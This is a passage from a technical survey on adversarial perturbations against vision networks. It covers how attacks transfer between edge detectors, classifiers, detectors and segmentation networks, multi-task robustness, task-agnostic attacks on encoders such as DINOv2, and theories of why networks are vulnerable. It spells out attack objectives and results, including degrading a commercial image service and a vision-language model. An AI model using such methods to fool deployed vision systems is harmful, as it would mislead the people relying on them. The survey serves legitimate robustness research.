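Xie and Tu started HED from a VGG16 trained on ImageNet and adjusted it on edge maps, so an attack on HED partly attacks the features that VGG16 uses to classify. This could explain why VGG16's performance fell the most. It cannot directly explain the drops in performance of the ResNets or of DeepLabv3+, which has an Xception backbone. The experiment also does not show how a detector trained only on edges would behave, because HED's training began with ImageNet labels. Repeating the attack with an HED trained from random weights would test this.

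The perturbations were also large enough to see, and Cosgrove and Yuille report no transfer results for smaller budgets. Their experiment shows that moderate, patterned perturbations made to attack edge detection harm other tasks, but not that imperceptible ones would.

The shuffled control has a less obvious problem. Shuffling preserves the size of every change but turns a smooth pattern into fine grain, which convolutional networks average away. If a filter averages a window of $k$ by $k$ pixels, a perturbation of $+\epsilon$ throughout the window changes its output by $\epsilon$, while one with random signs typically changes it by only $\epsilon/k$. With a budget of 16 and a window 5 pixels wide, those changes are 16 and 3.2. Part of the gap between 37.2% and 71.4% may therefore come from the smoothness of the perturbation rather than from HED's gradient.

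A better control would keep the perturbation's spatial frequencies but break its match with the picture. One could use the perturbation computed for a different photograph, or mirror the original from left to right, as Shah and colleagues did with pose networks. One could also keep the strength of each frequency and randomise its position.

*Regional Homogeneity* (2019) suggests that smoothness can matter a great deal. Li, Bai and colleagues noticed that perturbations made on adversarially trained classifiers have larger, more uniform areas than those made on ordinary ones. As one comparison, they divided the image into regions and randomly changed each by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, without using a gradient. At the default budget of 16, this raised the error rate of an adversarially trained classifier by 14.0 percentage points. Perturbations computed for each image on an ordinary network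 raised it by 6.9 points with FGSM and 7.8 with MI-FGSM. The target had been trained to resist gradient attacks, so the ranking may differ for undefended networks such as those in the edge study.

### Striped perturbations

Li and colleagues used the observation to build a method of their own. They pass the input gradient $g$ through a small module that ties together all the pixels of a region:

$$\hat g=\operatorname{RN}\big(\operatorname{conv}(g)\big)+g .$$

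Here conv mixes the three colour channels at each pixel. RN subtracts a region's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a scale and shift learned for that region. In the main experiments, each column of pixels is a region. The attack steps along the sign of $\hat g$ instead of $g$.

Li and colleagues train the module to raise the loss of an ordinary network. The module has only two parameters per region and twelve others, too few to adapt to each of 5,000 training pictures, so it learns to output nearly the same pattern for all of them. They then replace the gradient with zeros and use the sign of the result as a universal perturbation. The pattern consists of vertical stripes because every pixel in a column is treated the same way.

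The cross-task test applied perturbations computed on a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network to a Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG16 backbone. The detector's mAP fell from 69.2 to 43.1 with FGSM, 41.6 with MI-FGSM, 36.2 with MI-FGSM plus random resizing, and 31.6 with the stripes. The test did not include random stripes, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 31.6 required a gradient.

Even FGSM caused a loss of 26 points when transferred between networks with different backbones. In the DAG experiments, no single perturbation caused a loss of more than about 6 points on a network with a different backbone. The likely reason is that FGSM's perturbations are larger. A sign step with a budget of 16 changes nearly every value by 16 grey levels, while DAG's perturbations averaged well under one grey level.

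### Dispersion reduction

Most attacks differentiate a loss for one particular task. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, instead attack the features inside a classifier, using neither its output nor the true label. Write $F_k(x')$ for the features at layer $k$. Their method looks for the altered image whose features vary least:

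$$\min_{x'}\ \operatorname{Std}\big(F_k(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon ,$$

where Std is the standard deviation of all the values in the feature map. Lu and colleagues compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until the objects in it disappear. Each round computes the gradient of the standard deviation with respect to the pixels, steps against it and clips the result to the budget.

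To see why this should cause errors, suppose a later part of the network computes a score $y=w\cdot a$ from features $a$. A small step of size α that reduces the standard deviation changes the score by

$$\Delta y=-\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,a)}{\operatorname{Std}(a)} .$$

When the network has detected something, its features tend to be high where the weights are high, so the covariance between them is positive and flattening the features lowers the score. For example, weights of (−1, −1, 1, 1) and features of (0, 0, 4, 4) give a score of 8. Flattening the features to (1, 1, 3, 3) halves the score, and flattening them to (2, 2, 2, 2) brings it to zero. The method does not depend on the task because the score could stand for a class, a box or a letter.

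The derivation only covers the network that supplies the features. Transfer requires that flattening one network's features also flattens another's. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that it does, because early layers detect similar simple features in many networks. They found that middle layers worked best. The perturbation budget limits how far the variation can fall in early layers, and late layers have little variation to remove.

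### How much the method adds

Lu and colleagues made perturbations on three classifiers (VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-152) and applied them to five detectors and several segmentation networks, always with a perturbation budget of 16. They report that their method, dispersion reduction, beats the best alternative by 52% in detection and 31% in segmentation. The margins are smaller in their published averages. On COCO and PASCAL VOC, the detectors' mean mAP is 12.8 under dispersion reduction, 23% lower than the 16.7 under the best alternative.

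The averages also favour dispersion reduction, because it had only runs of 100 large steps, while the averages for the older attacks include runs of 20 small steps. The next table averages the ImageNet results over only the long runs, in which every attack takes 100 steps of 4 grey levels. The scores measure agreement with the network's own output on the unaltered images, which would score 100. DIM is MI-FGSM with random resizing, and TI-DIM also averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image.

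| Attack on the classifier | Five detectors, mAP | Two segmentation networks, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.3 | 22.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 11.5 | 20.7 |
| DIM | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| TI-DIM | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Dispersion reduction | 7.4 | 16.9 |

Dispersion reduction is still the most effective, but by only about 2 points. Plain PGD's result is more surprising because the method wasn't designed for transfer. Perturbations computed with it on a classifier reduced the detectors' agreement with their original output to only 13%.

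Lu and colleagues' results contradict the impression from Cosgrove and Yuille's edge study that perturbations made on classifiers hardly transfer. In the edge study, perturbations from VGG16 harmed a ResNet50 classifier no more than shuffled noise did. Lu and colleagues' MI-FGSM perturbations, also from VGG16, reduced a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone to a score of 4.7 out of 100. The attacks had the same budget, but Cosgrove and Yuille used ten steps of 2 grey levels and Lu and colleagues used 20 steps of one. The two studies tested different networks and used different scores, but a gap this wide suggests that something specific to the implementation weakened the edge study's classifier attack.

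Lu and colleagues ran no shuffled or random control, but noise alone is unlikely to explain their results, because the shuffled edge perturbation with the same budget lowered DeepLabv3+'s score by only about 6%. Smooth noise could do more harm, for the reason given above.

Shared backbones mattered less here than in the DAG experiments. Long PGD runs on VGG16 reduced the score of the Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone to 2.8, while long runs on ResNet-152, which is more closely related to that backbone, reduced it to 5.0. YOLOv3, which has a DarkNet backbone, was the most robust detector. It still scored 51.3 after a short PGD run on Inception v3, the weakest transfer from classification to detection in the study.

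The perturbations also worked against Google's commercial image service, which Lu and colleagues tested in 2019 with 100 pictures per task. They counted the service's answers on the unaltered pictures as correct. After dispersion reduction on VGG16, the service gave the same top label to 23% of pictures, still flagged 35% of the explicit ones, and read 4.1% of the words. For MI-FGSM, the figures were 41%, 62% and 15.9%. With so few pictures, the first two percentages have standard errors of 4 to 5 points, but the differences between the two attacks are larger.

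### Poor transfer within one task

Several studies report poor transfer between networks that perform the same task, which is surprising because these perturbations transfer easily between tasks. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* finds that perturbations barely transfer between segmentation networks, even when two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights.

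The attacks in that study aimed at chosen outputs, such as the outline of Hello Kitty. To transfer fully, they would have to make a second network produce the same false output, which is much harder than causing errors. The attacks' goals also differed between the experiments of Arnab and colleagues, who found weak transfer, and those of Agnihotri and colleagues, who found strong transfer.

Some attacks fail to transfer for reasons other than their goal. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests networks that compare two images of the same place and label what has changed. PGD's average success rate was 88.11% against the network that supplied the gradients and 4.43% against other networks. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was between two networks that share an encoder design, and the rate in the reverse direction was 12.76%. A perturbation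 has to affect the comparison between the two images, so these networks may depend on more specialised features than ordinary segmentation networks do.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, also describe transfer between segmentation networks as unsatisfactory, and attribute this to how the networks use context and to differences between their features. To improve transfer, they divide the image into regions, rearrange the information in them to create varied copies, and compute the perturbation on those copies. They report much better transfer across four segmentation networks and three backbones.

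Other researchers have built transfer attacks around a single task. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a survey, notes that these strategies differ widely between fields, and that transfer between object detectors depends closely on boundary information. This dependence is consistent with the damage done by HED's perturbations but doesn't explain it.

### Recent tests, and the missing one

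In the broadest recent test of transfer between tasks, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked six object detectors and five instance segmentation networks, which outline each object separately. They tested the perturbations made for each network on the others, using 1,000 road scenes, a perturbation budget of 16 and 40 steps of PGD per attack.

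The table shows what share of its original mAP each of four networks kept. R50 stands for a ResNet-50 backbone, and Swin-T for a small vision transformer.

| Attacked network | From Faster R-CNN, R50 | From Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | From Mask R-CNN, R50 | From Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, R50 (detection) | 0.6% | 61% | 29% | 82% |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T (detection) | 53% | 5% | 65% | 70% |
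| Mask R-CNN, R50 (segmentation) | 8% | 51% | 0.1% | 68% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T (segmentation) | 45% | 34% | 46% | 13% |

The perturbation from the ResNet-based detector removes almost all of the score of a segmentation network with the same backbone, but a detector with a transformer backbone keeps more than half of its score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the rest of the architecture.

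The evidence for this is convincing for the ResNets. Perturbations from RetinaNet, a different type of detector with the same backbone, left Mask R-CNN with only 3% of its score. The similarity between Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, which differ mainly in the part Mask R-CNN adds to draw masks, is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The transformers fit the conclusion less well. Mask2Former and the Swin-T detector also share a backbone type, yet Mask2Former's perturbation left that detector with 70% of its score. The attack on Mask2Former may have been too weak to transfer well, since Mask2Former itself kept 13% of its score when attacked directly.

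Detectors and instance segmentation networks both locate and classify objects, so moving between them is a smaller change of task than going from edges to labels. The transfer is also uneven. Perturbations from the ResNet-50 detector left Mask R-CNN with 8%, while those from Mask R-CNN left the detector with 29%. Mask R-CNN detects objects before outlining them, so an attack that prevents detection also ruins the masks.

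Attacks that transferred from one network to another often caused different mistakes in each. For example, an attack on Faster R-CNN made it report many more nonexistent riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did on the same images.

*Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) studies transfer between the image-and-text network CLIP and the detection and segmentation networks that reuse its backbone. Its attack builds the perturbation in stages to reduce conflicts between the tasks' gradients.

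None of these experiments includes human pose estimation. Perturbations made on one pose network transfer to other pose networks, but this does not show whether they harm classifiers or segmentation networks, or whether perturbations made on those networks change the joint positions that a pose network predicts.

The nearest evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who attacked the person detector in a top-down pose system and made the final poses much less accurate. But the pose network was working with the wrong boxes, so the result doesn't show that the perturbation disturbed the pose network itself. To test this, researchers could give the pose network correct boxes and add perturbations computed on a classifier such as ResNet-34. DeepPose and the chained network would be natural targets because both have ResNet-34 backbones.

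## Several tasks served by one network

A robot that needs to segment a room, estimate depth and find edges can run three separate networks. It takes less computation to run one backbone and give each task a small output network, or head, that reads the shared features. A single perturbation can then reach every task without having to transfer between separate networks. Mao, Gupta and colleagues nevertheless argue in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that damaging several tasks at once should be hard, because each task pulls the perturbation in a different direction.

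### When gradients cancel

Suppose the network performs $M$ tasks and the attacker tries to raise their average loss. With $r_i$ for the input gradient of task $i$, the gradient of the average is $R=\frac1M\sum_i r_i$. If the Euclidean length of the perturbation can be at most ε, the linear estimate of the largest possible rise is $\epsilon\lVert R\rVert_2$, where

$$\lVert R\rVert_2^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert_2^2+2\sum_{i<j}r_i\cdot r_j\Big).$$

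If two gradients of length 1 are parallel, their average also has length 1, and attacking both tasks is as easy as attacking one. If they are at right angles, their average has length $\sqrt2/2$, or about 0.71. The best joint step then raises each loss by about 0.71ε, while an attack on one task alone would raise its loss by ε.

If $M$ gradients of equal length are at right angles, their average is $1/\sqrt M$ times as long as each one, so 100 tasks would cut the rise in loss to a tenth. Mao and colleagues prove this for gradients that share one distribution with a mean of zero, and show that correlated gradients cancel less. They justify the zero mean by saying the model has converged, but training drives the gradient with respect to the weights towards zero, not the gradient with respect to the pixels.

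They also treat each pixel of a segmentation as a separate task, which would explain why segmentation is harder to attack than classification. To test this, they computed the gradient for random subsets of a segmentation network's output pixels. As they added pixels, the average gradient became shorter and accuracy under attack rose. The gain slowed once the pixels were close together, because neighbouring pixels have correlated gradients. Cancellation between pixel gradients makes the attack harder but does not prevent it, since CosPGD reduces segmentation scores to practically zero.

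The theorem covers only attacks on all tasks at once. An attacker who targets one task uses that task's gradient alone, so gradients from other tasks can't cancel it.

The angle between gradients is also less informative when the budget limits each pixel value separately, as in most experiments. Consider an image with two pixel values and two tasks whose gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles. A sign step of (ε, ε) harms each task as much as a direct attack would. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles, but their second components have opposite signs, and the joint step raises each task's loss only half as much as a direct attack. Under such a budget, tasks interfere only where their gradients have opposite signs for the same pixel value.

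### The gains in the experiments

On Cityscapes, Mao and colleagues trained networks for segmentation, depth estimation and image reconstruction, then used PGD to attack all of a network's tasks at once. Under this attack, a network trained only for segmentation had an mIoU of 15.75%, compared with 16.36% for the network trained on all three tasks. Depth estimation improved more, with its error falling from 6.81 to 5.81.

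Other attacks targeted one task at a time with a budget of 4. After 100 steps of PGD, a network trained only on segmentation scored 10.15% on that task, and one trained on both segmentation and image reconstruction scored 11.22%. After 100 steps of Houdini, the scores were 5.04% and 6.24%. Both networks were useless under either attack, so training on the extra task made little practical difference.

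The largest test used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks. Mao and colleagues paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten and attacked the main task. They report that the second task helped in 90 of 110 pairs and improved the result under attack by an average of 10.23%. Every second task reduced the error of two-dimensional edge detection, by 5% to 12%. Taskonomy's keypoint tasks mark distinctive points in a scene, not body joints, so the test does not cover human pose.

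Model selection inflates the count of 90. For each pair, Mao and colleagues trained with two weights for the second task and kept the more robust model. If the second task had no effect and the models differed only by chance, the better of the two would still beat the single-task model in about two thirds of the pairs, or 73. The advantage beyond that may be real, but the selection also inflates the average improvement.

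### Stronger attacks and different weights

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the study with 935 Taskonomy models in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021). They confirmed the benefit of extra tasks when they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length. Extra tasks did not reliably help when they limited the change to each pixel value instead, or at any perturbation budget above 4. With the larger backbones ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

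The comparison between the two kinds of limit may actually be between small and large perturbations. Ghamizi and colleagues give 8/255 as the size for both. As a Euclidean length in a 256 by 256 colour image, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.02 grey levels. The other limit allows a change of 8 to every value, which is over 400 times larger. The linear approximation behind the theorem should hold well for the smaller change and much less well for the larger one.

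They then tested whether the task weights in the training loss affect robustness. With weights tuned to stop any one task from dominating, models looked far more robust to ordinary PGD. The advantage disappeared under Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size during the attack, and under their own method, WGD, which reweights the tasks' gradients at each step. The entries show the relative increase in error, where 1 means the error doubled.

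| Attacked task | Extra task | Weights | PGD | Auto-PGD | WGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Depth | Equal | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Segmentation | Depth | Tuned | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Depth | Segmentation | Equal | 5.74 | 17.17 | 12.86 |
| Depth | Segmentation | Tuned | 1.25 | 18.27 | 12.66 |

Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the apparent protection to gradient masking. They argue in part that PGD concentrates on the dominant task, but this cannot explain the results in the PGD column, where the attack used the loss of only one task. A simpler explanation is that 25 steps of fixed size were too weak an attack on these models.

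They still recommend choosing extra tasks carefully, because they say each single-task model in their comparison has at least one multi-task version that is less vulnerable. Their results contradict this for occlusion edges, the outlines where one object hides another. Auto-PGD increased the relative error by 82 when the network had only that task, and by at least 135 when any of the four extra tasks was added with equal weight.

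### Which premise fails

The premise that all tasks have gradients of similar length fails most clearly. Suppose one gradient has length 1 and a second, at right angles to it, has length 5. Their average has length $\sqrt{26}/2$, or about 2.5, so adding the second task makes the network more vulnerable by this measure even though the gradients are uncorrelated. This happens whenever the new gradient is at right angles to the old one and more than $\sqrt3$ times as long.

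Mao and colleagues found that the average gradient became shorter with each task they added except depth estimation. They attribute this exception to the large range of depth values. In Ghamizi and colleagues' experiments, most of the increase in vulnerability came when they added segmentation.

Unequal gradient lengths also distort the attack. In the example, the joint step raises the second loss at 98% of the rate of a direct attack, but the first at only 20%. The first task then seems robust, although it has barely been attacked. Mao and colleagues simply summed the weighted losses, so this effect may have contributed to their finding that an attacker cannot defeat all tasks together.

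*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about attacks with several goals. It found that the obstacle was one gradient dominating the others, not conflict between them. Gradients from different network architectures were positively correlated.

### Balancing the gradients

Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed an attack around this problem in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Their method, GB-MTA, divides each task's gradient by its current loss before adding them:

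$$\delta\propto\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\nabla_x L_i}{L_i}\Big)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\sum_i\log L_i\Big).$$

The second form shows why this helps. If a depth loss measures error in centimetres instead of metres, the loss and its gradient become 100 times larger, and the depth task dominates an ordinary sum of the losses. The logarithm turns the factor of 100 into an added constant, which has no gradient, so the choice of units no longer matters.

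Tests of the attack used indoor scenes and three tasks: segmentation, depth and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). When the tasks shared the whole backbone, PGD on the summed losses at a budget of 8 worsened the scores by an average of 59%, and the balanced version by 89%, but an attack on depth alone reached 106%.

That last figure is a poor measure of damage to all tasks, because a depth error can grow without limit and pull up the average, while a segmentation score can fall by at most 100%. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of the damage that spreads to the other tasks. For the Auto-PGD version of the depth attack, that share implies that the depth error rose by roughly 300%, while the other two tasks worsened by about 46% on average. The balanced attack may therefore be better at harming all the tasks, even where its average is lower.

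Attacks on one task transferred better to the others when the tasks shared more of the backbone. An attack on segmentation did 2% as much relative damage to the other tasks as to segmentation when the tasks shared no layers, and 46% as much when they shared the whole backbone. For attacks on surface normals the figure rose from 17% to 53%, and for attacks on depth from 8% to 15%.

An attacker may prefer not to damage every task, because widespread errors are easier to notice. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) therefore proposes degrading chosen tasks while preserving the rest. When every task fails, the errors may also be inconsistent across tasks. Chen and colleagues attacked an object detector and an instance segmentation network together by summing their losses. The attack badly degraded both, but their outputs were inconsistent enough to reveal it. Chen and colleagues did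 not try to make the outputs consistent, so their results don't show whether an attacker could avoid detection that way.

### Attacking a general-purpose encoder

Many developers now start from a large pretrained encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2, freeze its weights, and train only a small head for their own task. Because the encoder is public, an attacker can compute gradients through it without knowing the head or its task.

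*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) used this access to build universal perturbations. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each image in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025). With $f(x)$ for the encoder's features and $\mu$ for their mean over ordinary images, their attack solves

$$\min_\delta\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\epsilon .$$

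A linear head scores class $c$ as $w_c\cdot(f(x)-\mu)+b_c$. If the attack drives the cosine to −1, the centred features point the opposite way, so every product $w_c\cdot(f(x)-\mu)$ changes sign, whatever the weights $w_c$ are. The features that supported the right class now lower its score. A smaller displacement doesn't guarantee this, because the features may have moved in a direction that doesn't affect the head's scores.

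As with LatentStealth, the cosine is at its maximum at the original photograph, so the gradient there is zero. The published algorithm still starts there, so presumably a random start or rounding error moves it away from that point.

Pulfer and colleagues tested the attack on two sizes of DINOv2 with heads for PASCAL VOC. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 2.6 grey levels. A vision transformer produces a set of features for each patch of the image, called a patch token, and another for the whole image, called the class token. The attack can displace either type of token. The table gives classification accuracy and segmentation mIoU, both in per cent.

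| What the attack used | ViT-S, classification | ViT-S, segmentation | ViT-B, classification | ViT-B, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

At this perturbation size, a single attack that displaces the patch tokens damages both tasks nearly as much as attacking each task through its own loss. Because the damage is almost complete either way, the joint attack might still prove weaker when the perturbation is smaller.

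The classification attack reduces segmentation performance to below 20%, while the segmentation attack leaves classification performance above 40%. Pulfer and colleagues' claim that attacks built for one task have limited effect on others therefore holds only for the segmentation attack.

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) attacked DINOv2 on depth estimation, classification and segmentation, using each task's own loss and a budget of 3. The depth error rose from 0.55 to 6.41, while classification accuracy fell to zero and segmentation to 10.5%. All three tasks are therefore vulnerable, but since each attack used a separate perturbation, the results don't show that one perturbation can ruin all three together.

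Silva, Becattini and Seidenari come closer to testing that in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025). Their attack needs no labels. It aims to displace the encoder's final features and to change its attention, the weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. To change the attention, it multiplies the original and altered weights and minimises the sum of the products, which moves attention to patches that had received little of it.

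With a budget of 2, the combined attack succeeded on 98.4% of images for the classifier ViT-B/16, against 99.9% for PGD using the true labels. Changing attention alone succeeded on 86.4%. Silva and colleagues report that attacking attention works better than displacing the features for segmentation and depth, but worse for classification. Their attack also worsened DINOv2's depth estimates, though less than an attack on the depth loss did.

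These attacks also harm models that answer in words. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, which answers questions about pictures, by displacing the features of its image encoder. The attack did not use PaliGemma's much larger language model. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions with open answers.

An attacker can also choose which error the network makes. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) moves an image's features towards those of a second image. If the features matched exactly, every head would give the same output for both images, so the attacker would not need to know the head. The attack succeeded on encoders trained with ten self-supervised methods.

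All of this depends on the developer keeping the public weights. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the original DINOv2 and applied them to versions that they had trained further on ImageNet. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights in place, gave little protection: accuracy under attack was 10.4%. When they retrained all the weights, it was 92.4%. An attacker who has only the public copy can therefore no longer rely on that copy, but the retrained encoder may still be vulnerable to perturbations computed on it directly, which they did not test.

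## Explanations of the weakness and of its spread

Why a tiny change can cause a large error is a separate question from why the same change often causes errors in other networks, because a network could have weaknesses that no other network shares. Most published explanations answer one of these questions better than the other.

### What linearity explains

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets thousands of small harmful changes add up. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists linearity among the early explanations. This explanation doesn't require a complicated task, so it fits the finding that gradient-sign steps also fool an edge detector.

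*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives good evidence that a network's vulnerability depends on the size of its input gradient. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with six methods that make networks less sensitive to small changes, each at several strengths, and attacked them with PGD at a limit of about 1.3 grey levels. The average size of the input gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable a network was, whatever the training method.

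They also tested a consequence of the linear approximation. A sign step raises the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$, where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If training gives equal weight to an image and its altered copy, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\big[J(x)+J(x+\delta)\big]\approx J(x)+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert g\rVert_1 ,$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient. Networks trained on altered images and networks trained with the penalty did turn out almost equally accurate and equally vulnerable.

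The linear approximation works less well elsewhere. Under it, some of the harmful perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found should have lowered the loss. ViT-B/16 also lost far more accuracy after 200 attack steps than after ten, so its loss must be considerably nonlinear even within a tiny perturbation budget.

A large loss gradient doesn't always mean a fragile classifier. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten changes the loss and its gradient but none of the network's decisions, before or after an attack. Whether an attack causes an error depends on the size of the margin relative to the margin's own gradient. Linearity also doesn't explain why trained networks have gradients large enough for a small perturbation to close the margin.

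### Image size and starting weights

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the large gradients to the way engineers set a network's weights before training. Take one neuron that computes a weighted sum of $d$ pixel values. Its weights usually start as random numbers with a variance of about $1/d$, so that the output varies by about the same amount however many inputs there are. If the weights follow a bell curve, their average absolute value is about $0.8/\sqrt d$, and a sign step shifts the output by

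$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\approx 0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt d .$$

At a budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attack shifts the output by about 1.4 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 9.7 for a 224 by 224 one. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by 0.03 in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the shift would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$, because they held the average weight fixed. But the weights shrink as $d$ grows, so the shift grows only in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

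Depth and width make no difference to this growth. Suppose a network has $L$ layers of weights and hidden layers of $n_1,\dots,n_{L-1}$ units. Every path from a pixel to an output multiplies $L$ weights, and each weight has a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs, so each one blocks a path about half the time. The variance of a gradient entry is then

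$$n_1\cdots n_{L-1}\times\frac{2^L}{d\,n_1\cdots n_{L-1}}\times\frac{1}{2^{L-1}}=\frac2d ,$$

where the first factor counts the paths. The widths cancel, and only the number of pixel values remains.

The proof assumes that the weights have a mean of zero, are uncorrelated within a neuron and are independent between layers. It also assumes that the ReLUs block half their inputs regardless of the weights. It covers fully connected and ordinary convolutional networks, but not the attention layers of vision transformers. Residual connections break the assumption about variances, and average pooling weakens the growth.

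Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that training destroys the independence of the weights, so they rely on experiments for trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained similar networks at each size. After training, the summed gradient still grew with $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, by a margin that grew with $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, a network's gradients may return towards their initial values.

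A different objection is that a higher-resolution photograph contains more information and should be easier to classify. Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, but it need not make the network more vulnerable either. If a network gives each of four copies a quarter of the original weight, the sum of absolute weights does not change. Ordinary training did not produce this solution, but training on PGD examples came close, since the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then about the same at every image size.

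Vulnerability again grew with image size on real photographs from 12 groups of ImageNet classes. But PGD training achieved a better trade-off on the full 256 by 256 photographs than on shrunken copies, so high resolution is an advantage when training keeps gradients small.

Attacks transfer between two networks only if the networks' gradients point in similar directions, however large those gradients are. If the networks had independent random weights, the signs of their gradients would agree at about half the pixel values, and a perturbation made for one would affect the other no more than noise would.

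### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain the similar directions by what networks learn from the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

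$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb E\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0 .$$

Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps to predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. Such a pattern can be useful without being robust, because an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image. Different networks trained on similar data will probably learn some of the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses these shared patterns will fool all the networks.

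The main experiment tested whether such patterns exist:

1. Take a training image, for instance of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

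Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class either at random for each image or by a fixed rule, such as changing all dogs to cats. The table gives the new network's accuracy in per cent. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
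| Altered images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is more convincing, despite the lower accuracy, because a network that learned from these images what dogs look like would label the dogs in the test "cats". The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, which evidently contain patterns that help to recognise real cats.

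In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the faint patterns by building new training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A classifier trained normally on these images partly withstood attacks. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

This seems to attribute the vulnerability to the data, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute it to the networks. The two findings are compatible because vulnerability can fall when the training images change and can also rise when the same images are only enlarged.

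### The replies

Several research groups published replies in the online journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical groups could not refute the experiments, and instead replicated and extended them. Two replies, by Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, nevertheless limit what can be concluded from the experiments.

Goh pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" may also add faint features that people would recognise as a cat's. He measured this leakage for the randomly chosen classes and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. This leakage does not undermine the result for the fixed rule, because the visible features there point to the wrong class.

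Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network cannot learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that useful but fragile features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples not caused by such features "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Fragile features therefore explain some attacks, and Nakkiran's examples suggest that these are the ones likely to transfer.

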